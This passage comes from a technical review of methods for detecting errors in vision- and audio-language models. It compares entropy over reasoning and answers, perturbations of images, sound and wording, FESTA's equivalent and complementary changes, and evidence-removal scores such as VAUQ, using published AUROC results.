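| InternVL3-8B, when it reasoned | 0.602 | 0.608 | 17 |

Answer entropy became no better than guessing at predicting errors in the Qwen model but remained useful in GLM, so reasoning does not always make it uninformative. Singal attributes the difference to how the developers trained the models. With about 35 errors, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so the advantage of reasoning entropy is plausible for Qwen and unproven for the other two models.

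The drop from 0.899 to 0.492 probably overstates the effect of reasoning. The Instruct model answered every question, but the Thinking model gave no clear answer to 22 per cent of them. Singal left those out of the calculation, which therefore excluded some of the questions on which the Thinking model was least sure. Singal also took the most probable token at each step, so it is an open question whether answer entropy would recover with random sampling.

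The Qwen model was more confident when it said "yes" than when it said "no", regardless of whether it was right, so using only "yes" answers removes this bias. But a user who wants to catch every kind of error needs a score that works on both. Across all the clear answers, reasoning entropy had an AUROC of 0.636 on POPE, compared with 0.554 for answer entropy. On HallusionBench, which contains visual illusions and edited images, reasoning entropy had an AUROC of 0.768 and answer entropy 0.602. The gap was largest on 97 open-ended questions from the VQAv2 dataset, at 0.733 for reasoning entropy and 0.467 for answer entropy.

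*Don't Blink* supports the same conclusion with more models and tasks. It tests Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and GLM-4.6V-Flash on 300-question samples from MathVista, HallusionBench and MMMU-Pro. Entropy averaged over the whole response, including the reasoning, was higher for wrong answers in all nine model-dataset combinations, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.85. Entropy over the answer alone was higher for wrong answers in only five. On HallusionBench, GLM's wrong answers had clearly lower answer entropy than its right ones (0.055 versus 0.096 bits), so answer entropy can fail with another GLM version and other questions, even though it worked for that model family in Singal's test.

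The nine comparisons exclude responses that did not finish normally, many because the model kept repeating itself. This removed 125 of the smallest model's 300 responses on MMMU-Pro. A user could flag most such responses without an entropy score.

An average over the reasoning may also discard information about when the model was uncertain. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) treats a text model's uncertainty as a series of values over its reasoning. On mathematical and logical problems, the shape of that series strongly predicted whether the final answer was right.

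Uncertainty in the reasoning, like uncertainty in the answer, can be low even when the model is wrong. In 11 of the 34 cases where Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking invented an object on POPE, its reasoning had lower entropy than the median for correct "yes" answers. Low entropy also doesn't show that the model is still using the image. In *Don't Blink*, attention to the relevant part of the picture fell by more than half between the start of the reasoning and the end of the answer. For two of the three models on MMMU-Pro, low entropy was a less reliable sign of correctness when attention to the image was low. Low attention did not have this effect on MathVista, perhaps because the model could copy what it needed from a diagram early on and then calculate in text.

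### When the provider hides the reasoning

Customers of the leading commercial services can't compute entropy over the reasoning, because they get neither its token probabilities nor its text. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, Claude's raw reasoning is never available. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, but recent models leave it out by default. Customers can't switch reasoning off on several models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI does not return the reasoning text either, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which it recommends for most reasoning tasks, rejects requests to answer without reasoning.

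Agreement between sampled answers can still be measured when the model reasons first, because it requires only the final answers. But sampling becomes expensive because customers pay for the hidden reasoning tokens. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking wrote an average of 1,373 reasoning tokens per MathVista question, so ten samples would take nearly 14,000 tokens to produce ten very short answers. Taking fewer samples costs less but ranks errors less well. Asking the model whether its answer is right is also cheaper, but the results are mixed when the model reasons first.

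The amount of reasoning is even easier to obtain. OpenAI reports the exact number of reasoning tokens with each response. Anthropic bills for the full reasoning as output, so a customer can estimate its length by subtracting the visible answer's tokens from the billed total. Models tend to write longer reasoning when a problem is hard for them. In Singal's test on POPE, reasoning length had an AUROC of 0.686 for detecting errors of all kinds, better than the entropy of either the reasoning or the answer. On HallusionBench, its AUROC was 0.630, well below that of reasoning entropy.

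Output length separates right answers from wrong ones much better on some tasks than on others. In Althoubi's study, its AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics and from 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median length of reasoning on four text benchmarks was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, but the ranges of lengths for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

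A cut-off chosen on one task may also be useless on another. Singal set a length limit that rejected the longest fifth of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's clear answers on POPE. On HallusionBench, where the model reasons at greater length, the same limit left only 23 per cent of the questions answered. A customer would need to set the limit on questions like those the system will face, and keep the reasoning-effort setting fixed, because it also affects length. All these tests used open models, so it is uncertain how well token counts predict errors in GPT-6.2 Astra or the current Claude models.

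Reading the summary for signs of doubt is unlikely to add much. Althoubi counted phrases such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's full output on MATH-500 and got an AUROC of 0.81. Adjusting for output length lowered the AUROC to 0.47, so the hedges had predicted errors only because longer texts contain more of them.

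## What do small changes to the image, sound or wording reveal?

Repeating a question rarely exposes a confident error, because the input stays the same. A user can instead make a small change that should not affect the correct answer, such as rewording the question or adding faint noise to the picture. Bhattacharya and colleagues call a change equivalent if the task stays the same and an ideal model would still give the same answer. If the tested model's answer changes, that answer depended on something that should not matter.

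Suppose a user words a question about a bird in five ways. With three of the wordings, the model gives "marsh tit" a probability of 0.99 and "willow tit" 0.01, and with the other two it does the reverse. The entropy for any one wording is 0.06, so repeating that wording would show almost no uncertainty. Averaged over all five, "marsh tit" has a probability of 0.60 and the entropy is 0.67. The extra 0.62 comes entirely from the changes in wording.

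A model may give the same wrong answer after every change to the image, sound or wording, and it may change a right answer because it is sensitive to irrelevant details. The probe ranks errors well only if wrong answers change more often than right ones.

### Rewording the question

In *Consistency and Uncertainty*, Khan and Fu (2024) applied the idea to vision-language models. The tested model first answers the original question. A second, small model receives the image and that answer, and writes new questions that the answer would fit. The tested model then answers up to five of these, and the score is the share of its answers that match the first one.

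Many of the new questions were not true rewordings. For "What make is the bike?", with the answer "bmw", the new question was "what brand of motorcycle?", which keeps the meaning. For "What type of food are the people eating?", with the answer "big sandwich", it was "why are the people hungry?" Khan and Fu argue that a new question needs only the same answer, not the same meaning, but this second example changes both. Even so, answers that stayed the same were more often right on all three question sets, though the link was weakest on the adversarial questions of AdVQA.

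The benefit for selective prediction is less clear than it appears in the published tables. On OK-VQA, the model BLIP could answer 25 per cent of all questions at a 20 per cent error rate if it abstained when its own confidence was low. Among questions where all five new answers matched, it could answer 44 per cent at the same error rate. But only about 40 per cent of the questions were in that group, so BLIP could answer roughly 18 per cent of the full set, fewer than without the filter. On AdVQA, at a 30 per cent error rate, BLIP could answer 9 per cent of all questions but only 4 per cent of those where all five new answers matched. All these figures rely on BLIP's internal confidence, so they do not show how well rewording would work for a user who has only the answers.

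### Asking for the same fact another way

In *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, Feng, Htut and colleagues (2024) varied the question more freely, allowing questions about something else as long as answering them required the same fact. In the bird example, a user might ask whether the bird digs its own nest hole, since willow tits do and marsh tits normally don't.

DiverseAgentEntropy runs five separate conversations with the same text model. Each starts with a different question, one of which is the original, and the model also answers the original question in every conversation. In later rounds, the software adds to a conversation the question and latest answer from another conversation that reached a different answer, and the model keeps or revises its own. The exchange stops when all five answers agree, when the answers have not changed for two rounds, or when it reaches a fixed limit.

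The score is the entropy of the final answers, with more weight on conversations whose answer rarely changed. Each conversation's weight is proportional to R − r + 1, where R is the number of rounds and r is the number of rounds in which the answer changed. Suppose that, over four rounds, the answer is always "1998" in three conversations, changes once and ends as "1998" in a fourth, and changes three times and ends as "1999" in a fifth. The weights are 5, 5, 5, 4 and 2, so "1999" gets a share of 2/21 and the entropy is 0.31. With equal weights it would be 0.50.

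Over five sets of questions, the AUROC was 0.833 for Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 0.792 for semantic entropy from five repeated answers. For Llama 3 70B it was 0.713, compared with 0.694. Feng and colleagues also looked at questions on which all five conversations ended with the right answer. Depending on the model and question set, 11 to 33 per cent of the first-round answers to these questions had been wrong. The models could evidently reach the right answer, but whether they gave it at first depended on how the conversation began.

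Even after discussion, the conversations converged on a wrong answer for 10 per cent of a sample of 50 questions that the model could not answer. Wang and Zhang also rate the method's cost as high, compared with medium for ordinary repeated sampling. The discussion seems to be necessary, because varied questions alone produced too much disagreement. With discussion, Claude's abstention rate fell from 34 to 22 per cent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 86 to 88 per cent.

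### Blurring the picture as well

*VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) changes the image and the question together. It blurs the image to five degrees and has a small language model reword the question five times, with increasing freedom. It pairs the mildest blur with the mildest rewording, and so on up to the strongest, and takes one answer for each pair. The score is the discrete semantic entropy of the five answers, and the method flags the original answer as wrong if the score exceeds 1. Five answers with only two distinct meanings always score below 1, so a flag requires at least three.

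Here is how often the method correctly judged whether LLaVA-1.5-7B's answer was right or wrong on the 218 questions of MM-Vet.

| What changes between the five answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated sampling) | 72.5% |
| Wording only | 74.3% |
| Blur only | 77.1% |
| Both | 82.1% |

The gains over repeated sampling correspond to 4, 10 and 21 questions. They also depend heavily on the settings. Other ranges of blur gave 74 to 76 per cent. Using a 7-billion-parameter model to reword the questions, instead of the 3-billion one, lowered the result to 73 per cent, and using a half-billion one lowered it to 51. Zhang and colleagues compared these settings on the same 218 questions, so the 82 per cent is probably an overestimate.

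Scoring the methods at a fixed threshold is another problem, because anything that raises entropy across the board produces more flags. If a model is wrong on most questions, more flags mean more correct judgements, even if the method is no better at ranking wrong answers above right ones. VL-Uncertainty's advantage over semantic entropy largely disappears in AUROC. Ta and colleagues compared the two methods on A-OKVQA, and both averaged 0.715 over five models. VL-Uncertainty was ahead on two and behind on three.

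A later version of the method, described in *Uncertainty-o* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), did better in its designers' own tests. For InternVL, its AUROCs were 0.02 to 0.05 higher than those of semantic entropy on three sets of image tasks. The designers also tested GPT-4o, one of the few closed models in this literature. On MM-Vet, the method's AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.561, compared with 0.528 for semantic entropy. Neither was much better than guessing, which would score 0.5.

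### Ten noisy copies of one picture

Visual Semantic Entropy, the method that Ta and colleagues propose, changes only the image. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the question about the original image at a temperature of 0. This is the answer to be graded.
2. Software makes ten copies of the image and adds slight random noise to every pixel, with a standard deviation of 20.
3. The model answers the same question once for each copy, at a temperature of 1.
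4. An entailment model measures how far apart the ten answers are in meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups the close ones.
5. From each group, the method picks a prototype, the answer with the smallest total distance to the rest of its group.
6. The score is the average distance between the prototypes of two answers drawn at random.

If group k contains a share wₖ of the answers and has the prototype pₖ, the score is

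Σ wₖ wₗ d(pₖ, pₗ), summed over all k ≠ l

where d is the distance in meaning. Suppose the ten answers are "willow tit" six times, "marsh tit" three times and "small bird" once. Let the distance between the two species be 0.9, and the distance from either of them to "small bird" 0.4. Each pair counts twice, once in each order, so the score is

2 × (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.40

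If "small bird" came up three times and "marsh tit" once, the score would fall to 0.28, because the answers would then differ mostly in how specific they are. Discrete semantic entropy is 0.90 in both cases.

On A-OKVQA, the method had AUROCs of 0.724 to 0.798 for five models, 0.02 to 0.10 above semantic entropy. On OK-VQA, it led by only about 0.01 for three of four models and by 0.06 for the fourth. Most of the improvement comes from the noise rather than the new formula, as these A-OKVQA results show.

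| Model | Semantic entropy | Semantic entropy with noisy images | Visual Semantic Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.702 | 0.761 | 0.783 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.732 | 0.775 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.747 | 0.788 | 0.798 |

Noise alone added 0.04 to 0.06. Ta and colleagues report a larger gain of 0.095 from adding noise to the nearest-neighbour score for Gemma 3, but they measured it from a starting value of 0.651. Their main comparison gives 0.700 for the same score and model, and measuring from that value would roughly halve the gain.

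Adding noise takes almost no extra computation for someone who already samples ten answers, because the number of calls stays the same. It also works with commercial services that fix the temperature, since the user still controls the input. If the service doesn't allow a temperature of 0, the user would have to take the graded answer from an ordinary run on the original image.

### Does the noise test what the model sees?

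The designers intend the score to reflect ambiguity in the picture. To check this, they located the objects mentioned in the A-OKVQA questions and answers and added noise either only there or only elsewhere. The AUROC was 0.791 with noise on the objects, 0.752 with noise elsewhere and 0.783 with noise on the whole image. The last figure matches the result for Qwen2.5-VL, on which the same formula scored 0.711 without noise. More than half of the gain therefore remained when the noise was only outside the relevant objects. Some of the benefit apparently comes from disturbing the model in general and has little to do with testing how it interprets the evidence.

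The results on misleading pictures are uneven. On ViLP, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL rose from 0.535 with semantic entropy to 0.650. For Gemma 3 it went from 0.660 to 0.665, a difference that could easily be due to chance on 900 questions. On VLM-are-biased, the AUROC rose for both models, from 0.728 to 0.826 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.700 to 0.776 for Gemma 3.

An AUROC of 0.65 still means that many confident errors persist when noise is added. Among ViLP errors where Qwen2.5-VL had encoded the picture confidently, noise raised answer entropy by 0.16 on average. Entropy rises by 0.33 when one answer in ten differs from the rest, so the average rise is equivalent to one answer in ten changing on half of the questions and none changing on the other half.

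### Is wording the wrong thing to change?

Ta and colleagues argue against rewording the question. They combined several paraphrases of a question with several noisy copies of its image, collected an answer for every combination and grouped the answers by meaning. For each group, they calculated the share of answers from its most frequent paraphrase ("text purity") and the share from its most frequent image copy ("image purity"). They averaged each measure over the groups, weighted by group size.

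Pairing each of three paraphrases with each of three image copies gives nine answers. If the first paraphrase always leads to "marsh tit" and the other two always lead to "willow tit", text purity is 67 per cent and image purity is 33 per cent. If all nine answers agreed, both purities would be 33 per cent.

On ViLP, text purity was higher for all four models tested: 54 against 39 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL, 54 against 43 for LLaVA-NeXT, 48 against 40 for InternVL3.5 and 37 against 35 for Gemma 3. So the answers depended more on the paraphrase than on the noise. Ta and colleagues conclude that methods that reword the question mostly measure sensitivity to the prompt.

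This is partly because a strong change was compared with a weak one. By their own measurements on A-OKVQA, a paraphrase moved the combined representation of image and question nearly five times as far as the noise did (0.056 versus 0.012). More importantly, purity doesn't measure whether the answers are right. Sensitivity to wording is a useful warning if rewording changes the model's wrong answers more easily than its right ones. Only a ranking test can show whether it does, and the results of these tests conflict. These are mean AUROCs over five models.

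| Questions | Nothing changed | Wording changed | Image changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 0.715 | 0.700 | 0.775 | 0.715 |
| BLINK | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| VSR | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The first row, from Ta and colleagues, compares complete methods, each with its own formula: semantic entropy, Khan and Fu's score, Visual Semantic Entropy and VL-Uncertainty. The other two rows are baselines that Bhattacharya and colleagues ran for FESTA, which uses complementary changes as well as equivalent ones. These baselines all use entropy, so they give a cleaner comparison of what to change, but both question sets are small.

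BLINK and VSR test where objects are in relation to each other. On these benchmarks, changing the image did slightly worse than repeating the same input, perhaps because noise and blur don't alter the arrangement of objects or whatever confuses the model about it. A-OKVQA has more questions about what things are, and noise can make things harder to recognise. Rewording sometimes helps even on misleading pictures. On VLM-are-biased, Khan and Fu's rewording-based score reached 0.737 for Gemma 3, above semantic entropy's 0.700, though on ViLP it was close to guessing for both models. The evidence supports noise as a good default for questions about recognising things, but not the broader claim that rewording is the wrong probe.

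### When a change is not neutral

Whether a change preserves an image's meaning depends on the question. Converting a photograph to greyscale does not affect whether the cat is to the left of the car, but it removes the answer to "What colour is the car?" A horizontal flip changes the first answer and leaves the second intact. If the question is which species a bird belongs to, flipping a photograph of a willow tit does not change the answer, but blurring it could erase the pale wing panel that identifies the bird. This is the reverse of the classification by Zhang and colleagues, who list flipping, rotation and cropping as changes that alter meaning and blur as one that preserves it.

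Noise is most likely to obscure fine detail. Noise that is barely noticeable on a large object can make a distant street sign or the small print on a label unreadable. If the model read the sign correctly in the original image but guesses on the noisy copies, its answers will vary and the score will flag a correct answer as uncertain. The variation then reflects damage to the image rather than the model's uncertainty about the original.

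Stronger changes make this worse. Ta and colleagues varied the noise from a standard deviation of 20 to 500 and got the best results at 20, the lowest value they tried, so even weaker noise might work better. Neither blur nor noise was consistently better. On A-OKVQA, blur slightly beat noise for Gemma 3 (0.782 to 0.778) but did worse for Qwen2.5-VL (0.749 to 0.783).

Rewording can fail in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that very small language models struggled to preserve the meaning of complex questions, while larger ones tended to add unnecessary details. Feng and colleagues checked a sample of their generated questions and found that about 95 per cent still required the original fact.

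A change that isn't strictly neutral can still improve the ranking on average. Hiding random patches of the image, which can remove evidence, gave Ta and colleagues AUROCs of 0.793 and 0.783 for the two models, slightly better than noise, though they report only the best of several strengths. But an average over mixed questions can hide a failure on one kind, such as questions about colour or text. Someone who has questions with known answers could check this by comparing the model's accuracy on the original and changed inputs, separately for each kind of question. A clear drop would show that the change is removing evidence.

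### Changes to sound

There is little research on audio. Kuan and colleagues note that the methods they tested come largely from text models and do not target uncertainty about the audio itself. Grace and Wang also note that many recent methods for vision-language models remain untested on audio. Uncertainty-o and FESTA are the main exceptions.

Zhang and colleagues tested one model, OneLLM, by changing the volume, pitch, timbre and timing of recordings and rewording the prompts. Using both changes together gave an AUROC of 0.777 on Clotho, 0.681 on ClothoAQA and 0.567 on AudioCaps, compared with 0.621, 0.567 and 0.509 for semantic entropy. They tested the two kinds of change separately only on AudioCaps, where rewording alone gave 0.530 and changing the sound alone gave 0.526. Changes that preserved the content, such as adjusting the volume, generally worked better than those that altered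 it.

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested 100 questions each on the order, duration and number of sounds. On order questions, changing the sound made almost no difference for two audio-language models that answered directly. The AUROC went from 0.66 to 0.65 for Qwen2-Audio and from 0.54 to 0.55 for SALMONN. Changing the sound helped only in a two-stage system, where SALMONN described the recording and a text model answered from the description, which raised the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.83. On counting questions, changing the sound gave an average AUROC of 0.49, and changing both the sound and the wording gave an average of 0.41, which is worse than guessing.

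Neutral changes are just as hard to define for sound as for images. Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that trimming a sound is harmless if the question is which sound came first, but not if the question is which lasted longest. The same goes for other common changes. Shifting the pitch could alter the answer to a question about a speaker's age or a melody's key, and changing the volume of one sound could alter which is the loudest.

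Neither study covers newer models such as Qwen2.5-Omni or Audio Flamingo 3, so it is still unclear whether adding faint noise to a recording would improve on repeated sampling as much as adding it to a picture does.

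## What happens when the evidence is altered or removed?

Equivalent changes leave the correct answer the same, so a model that ignores the picture passes every test built from them. Complementary changes, such as replacing "left" with "right" in a question, can expose such a model because the correct answer should change. This also works for sound. If someone adds a dog's bark to a recording and asks again how many sounds it contains, the correct number goes up. A model that repeats its old answer after a complementary change is not using the evidence that changed.

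Models often give the answer that would usually be correct, even when the image shows otherwise. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tests them on images edited to contradict an ordinary expectation. For many models and subjects, wrong answers were much more often the expected answer than anything else. Questions about counting and fashion were especially hard. The prompts in the main test stated the usual expectation, which may have encouraged these errors.

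### FESTA's score

FESTA, the black-box method of Bhattacharya and colleagues, combines equivalent and complementary changes. The model first gives its most probable answer to the original input. It then answers a set of equivalent inputs and a set of complementary inputs. Let s be the share of equivalent inputs on which it keeps its original answer, and let c be the share of complementary inputs on which it gives a different one. The score is

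U = −ln s − ln c

The formula comes from comparing the tested model with two imaginary ones. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far a distribution q is from a reference distribution p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)]

A perfectly consistent model would give the original answer with probability 1 on every equivalent input. Using that model as the reference sets p to 1 for the original answer and 0 for all others, which leaves only the term ln(1/s), or −ln s. For complementary inputs, the method merges all other answers into one category, "different". A perfectly sensitive model would give this category a probability of 1, which leaves −ln c. Neither reference depends on the correct answer, so computing the score doesn't require an answer key.

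Suppose a model keeps its answer on 7 of 8 equivalent inputs but changes it on only 2 of 8 complementary ones. Then

U = −ln(7/8) − ln(2/8) = 0.134 + 1.386 = 1.52

Almost all the uncertainty here comes from the model's failure to react. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the shares, so ranking answers by U is the same as ranking them by s × c (0.22 in this case), and one low share is enough to make an answer look uncertain.

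Merging the other answers loses some information when there are more than two options. If two added barks raise the correct count from 3 to 5, a model that changes its answer from 3 to 4 gets full credit for changing, even though 4 is wrong.

### Why entropy misses a model that never reacts

If a model answers "yes" to all 16 inputs, its answers have zero entropy on both the equivalent and the complementary inputs. A model that correctly switched to "no" on every complementary input would also have zero entropy there, because entropy depends only on how evenly the answers split, not on which answer they favour. Two changes in eight and six changes in eight both give an entropy of 0.56. FESTA's second term is 1.39 for two changes and 0.29 for six, and it grows without limit as c approaches zero.

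If c is zero, the score is infinite. This will happen often, because the method is meant to catch models that never react. It can also happen by chance, since a model that changes its answer with probability 0.2 has a 17 per cent chance of never doing so on eight inputs. Bhattacharya and colleagues give no rule for zero counts. Infinite scores can still be ranked above finite ones, but they all tie, whether the model kept its answer on all the equivalent inputs or on half of them.

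A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to the total, so that 0 of 8 becomes 0.5/9 and contributes 2.89. This can change the order of the answers. An answer that the model keeps on all eight equivalent inputs and never changes on complementary ones scores infinity without the correction and 2.95 with it. An answer that the model keeps on two equivalent inputs and changes on one complementary input scores 3.47 without the correction and 3.07 with it, so the second answer scores higher only after the correction. Published AUROCs could therefore depend on the choice of correction, which anyone who reimplements the method has to make.

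### FESTA's results

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested five open vision-language models of 5.6 to 12 billion parameters on two-option questions, 143 from BLINK and 100 from VSR. For sound, they tested Qwen2-Audio, SALMONN and the two-stage system built on SALMONN, with 100 four-option questions per task.

For images, the researchers altered the question by replacing a relation such as "in front of" with its opposite. They avoided the word "not" because language models often handle negation badly. For audio, they altered the recording by swapping the positions of sounds for questions about order, adding sounds for questions about number, and replacing the longest or shortest sound with a new one for questions about duration.

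By default, each image question required 112 extra calls, 56 with equivalent inputs (14 versions of the image times 4 wordings) and 56 with complementary ones. Each audio question required 120. The AUROCs below are averaged over the models.

| Questions | Repeated sampling | Best baseline average | FESTA's inputs scored with entropy | FESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
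| VSR | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Order of sounds | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Duration of sounds | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Number of sounds | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.77 |

FESTA beat the best baseline average by 0.17 to 0.26, a much larger gain than repeated sampling usually gets from added noise or rewording. The baselines included repeated sampling, equivalent changes to one or both parts of the input, and self-reported confidence. Replacing FESTA's KL-based score with ordinary entropy removed most of the advantage, as the entropy column shows, so the gain does not come simply from making more calls.

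Results for individual models are less certain. Qwen2.5-VL answered 95 of the 100 VSR questions correctly, so its AUROC of 0.92 on VSR depends on only five errors. On BLINK, where it made about 17 errors, repeated sampling already reached 0.86, compared with 0.93 for FESTA. For Qwen2-Audio on duration, FESTA only matched self-reported confidence, at 0.75.

On the counting questions, Qwen2-Audio was right 21 per cent of the time and SALMONN 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. If all the right answers were lucky guesses, no score could distinguish them from the wrong ones, but FESTA had AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.66 respectively. Perhaps the models did count properly on some questions and had a strong bias towards wrong numbers on others. The way the researchers built the altered recordings may also have inflated these AUROCs.

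Both parts of the score contribute. On the order and duration tasks, the complementary inputs mattered more for Qwen2-Audio, while the equivalent inputs mattered more for SALMONN and the two-stage system. On the counting task, where accuracy was lowest, the complementary inputs contributed most.

### How many calls it takes

The default number of calls is far higher than necessary. The AUROCs below are the published results averaged over the models. In each heading, the smaller number of calls applies to images and the larger to audio.

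| Questions | 8 or 10 extra calls | 16 or 20 | 112 or 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| VSR | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Order of sounds | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Duration of sounds | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Number of sounds | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Even the smallest sets beat the best baseline average in every row, using about as much compute as drawing ten samples. The clearest drop from using fewer calls was for SALMONN on counting, which scored 0.65 with 20 calls and 0.55 with 10. Producing the changed inputs takes some extra compute because a language model has to write the new wordings.

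### Errors that still look certain

A model that systematically swaps left and right would get a perfect score of U = 0, because it would repeat its wrong answer on every equivalent input and switch to the opposite wrong answer on every complementary one. This could happen with a photograph of someone facing the camera, if the question means the person's left and the model answers with the viewer's.

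*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how common such errors are. The researchers asked models 383 left-right questions about images and about mirrored copies of the same images. Mirroring is a complementary change here because it reverses the correct answer. From the paper's accuracy and agreement figures, we can calculate how well mirroring an image once would detect errors if a user treated every unchanged answer as uncertain.

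| Model | Wrong answers that stayed the same | Right answers that stayed the same | AUROC of the flip test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 82 of 103 | 94 of 280 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15 of 38 | 18 of 345 | 0.67 |
| InternVL3-2B | 44 of 107 | 32 of 276 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 11 of 26 | 13 of 357 | 0.69 |

The flip test caught most of the errors of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which answered "left" to 71 per cent of the questions although "left" was correct for only 48 per cent. For the other three models, about 60 per cent of the wrong answers reversed when the image was flipped, so they were wrong both times but would have looked certain. Some of these may reflect mistakes in the answer key or a different understanding of "left". FESTA would probably do better than a single flip because it also uses changes that should not affect the answer and collects many more answers, but extra repetitions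 would not help with an error that reverses every time.

Another complementary change, swapping the two objects in the question, might catch some of these errors. "Is the cup to the left of the plate?" would become "Is the plate to the left of the cup?", and a correct answer should change. Cui and colleagues also tried this with three models, whose answers stayed the same in 64 to 93 per cent of left-right and up-down errors.

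One explanation they consider is that a model ignores the reference object and answers based on the other object's position in the picture. If the cup and the plate are both in the left half, such a model would say "left" for either one. Swapping the objects exposes the mistake, but mirroring the picture does not, because both objects move to the right half and the answer changes to "right", as it should. A user who relies on one kind of complementary change may therefore miss errors that another would reveal.

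### Designing complementary changes

Swapping opposites such as left and right is convenient because it reverses the correct answer, whatever that answer was. Most questions have no such opposite, so the change has to suit the task. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe their process as semi-automated, with limited human supervision, and expect more complex tasks to need additional work.

The experiments mostly left the images unchanged because complementary image changes are hard to generalise. In a small trial on 20 left-right questions from BLINK, changing the image instead of the question raised the mean AUROC over three models from 0.72 to 0.82. The score rose for Qwen2.5-VL (0.59 to 0.91) and Phi-4 (0.92 to 0.98) but fell for LLaVA-1.6 (0.66 to 0.57). With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance.

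Image-editing models may make such changes cheaply. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) uses a language model to pick a wrong option that a single local edit could make true, and an image editor to carry out the instruction. The editing succeeded in 4,396 of 5,079 attempts and cost about 643 yuan in total, or about 0.15 yuan per successful edit. Because the edits were meant as training material, the instructions included the correct answer, which someone estimating uncertainty doesn't have. The instructions also excluded details too small to see clearly.

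That exclusion matters because a complementary change should be about as subtle as the distinction in the original question. Suppose a model mistakes a willow tit for a marsh tit. If the editor turns the bird into a robin, almost any model will change its answer and appear sensitive to the evidence, even if it cannot tell the two tits apart.

FESTA's own tests covered only small open models and multiple-choice questions with single-token answers. The method needs only output text, so it could also be used on commercial models. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models with edited images, using 120 questions from OK-VQA. It checked whether the models' explanations matched what influenced their answers, but not whether the edits' effects on those answers predict errors. FESTA's performance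 on leading models therefore remains unknown.

### Removing the image

Researchers who remove the evidence don't need to design a new correct answer. If a model is just as confident without the picture, the picture probably contributed little to its confidence. Most methods of this kind compare token probabilities with and without the evidence, so they require grey-box access.

*Detecting Unreliable Responses in Generative Vision-Language Models via Visual Uncertainty* (Avestimehr, Aye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called visual contrast. The method removes the part of the image that is relevant to the question and measures how much the output probabilities change, on the hypothesis that they change little when an answer is unreliable. In tests of four models on A-OKVQA, visual contrast could match existing probability-based methods even when it used only the first token, though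 it was not always better.

Park and colleagues combine this idea with ordinary entropy in VAUQ. Let H be the mean token entropy of the answer with the image, and H₀ its entropy without the image. The score is

H − α(H₀ − H)

where α sets how much the image's contribution counts. Take two answers with an entropy of 0.1. Without the image, the entropy of one rises to 0.9 and that of the other to 0.15. Plain entropy treats them alike, but with α = 1 the scores are −0.70 and 0.05, so the answer that depends less on the image looks more uncertain.

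The full method hides only the image patches the model attends to most, which requires access to the model's internals. Blanking the whole image needs only token probabilities and worked nearly as well. On VisualCoT, a set of questions with marked evidence regions, the AUROCs for three models were 0.75, 0.67 and 0.76 with a blank image, compared with 0.78, 0.68 and 0.77 with the most-attended patches hidden. Hiding random patches worked slightly less well than blanking the whole image.

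Results on ViLP show why removal should supplement entropy, not replace it. These are the AUROCs for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Score | Ordinary images | Images that contradict common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Rise in entropy when key patches are hidden | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Both combined | 0.84 | 0.70 |

On ordinary images, a right answer often agrees with the language prior, so the model can stay confident without the picture, and entropy then rises little even though the answer is right. On contradictory images, a right answer has to come from the picture, so the rise in entropy becomes the better signal. The combination did well on both, although the best value of α varied between question sets. When Park and colleagues chose the settings on MM-Vet and applied them to CV-Bench, the AUROC fell only from 0.73 to 0.72.

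### Replacing the sound with silence

Grace and Wang tried the same approach on audio. In their multiple-choice tests, they ran the model once with the recording and once with silence, then calculated three scores from the first-token probabilities:

- Unexplained entropy is VAUQ's formula with α = 0.5 and silence in place of the masked image.
- Weighted support is p(p − p₀), where p is the probability of the chosen option with the recording and p₀ its probability with silence. High support means low uncertainty.
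- The L2 score measures how far the whole probability distribution moves, regardless of direction. A large movement means low uncertainty.

If a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 with the recording and 0.3 with silence, the weighted support is 0.54. If the model already gives "dog" 0.85 with silence, the weighted support is only 0.045.

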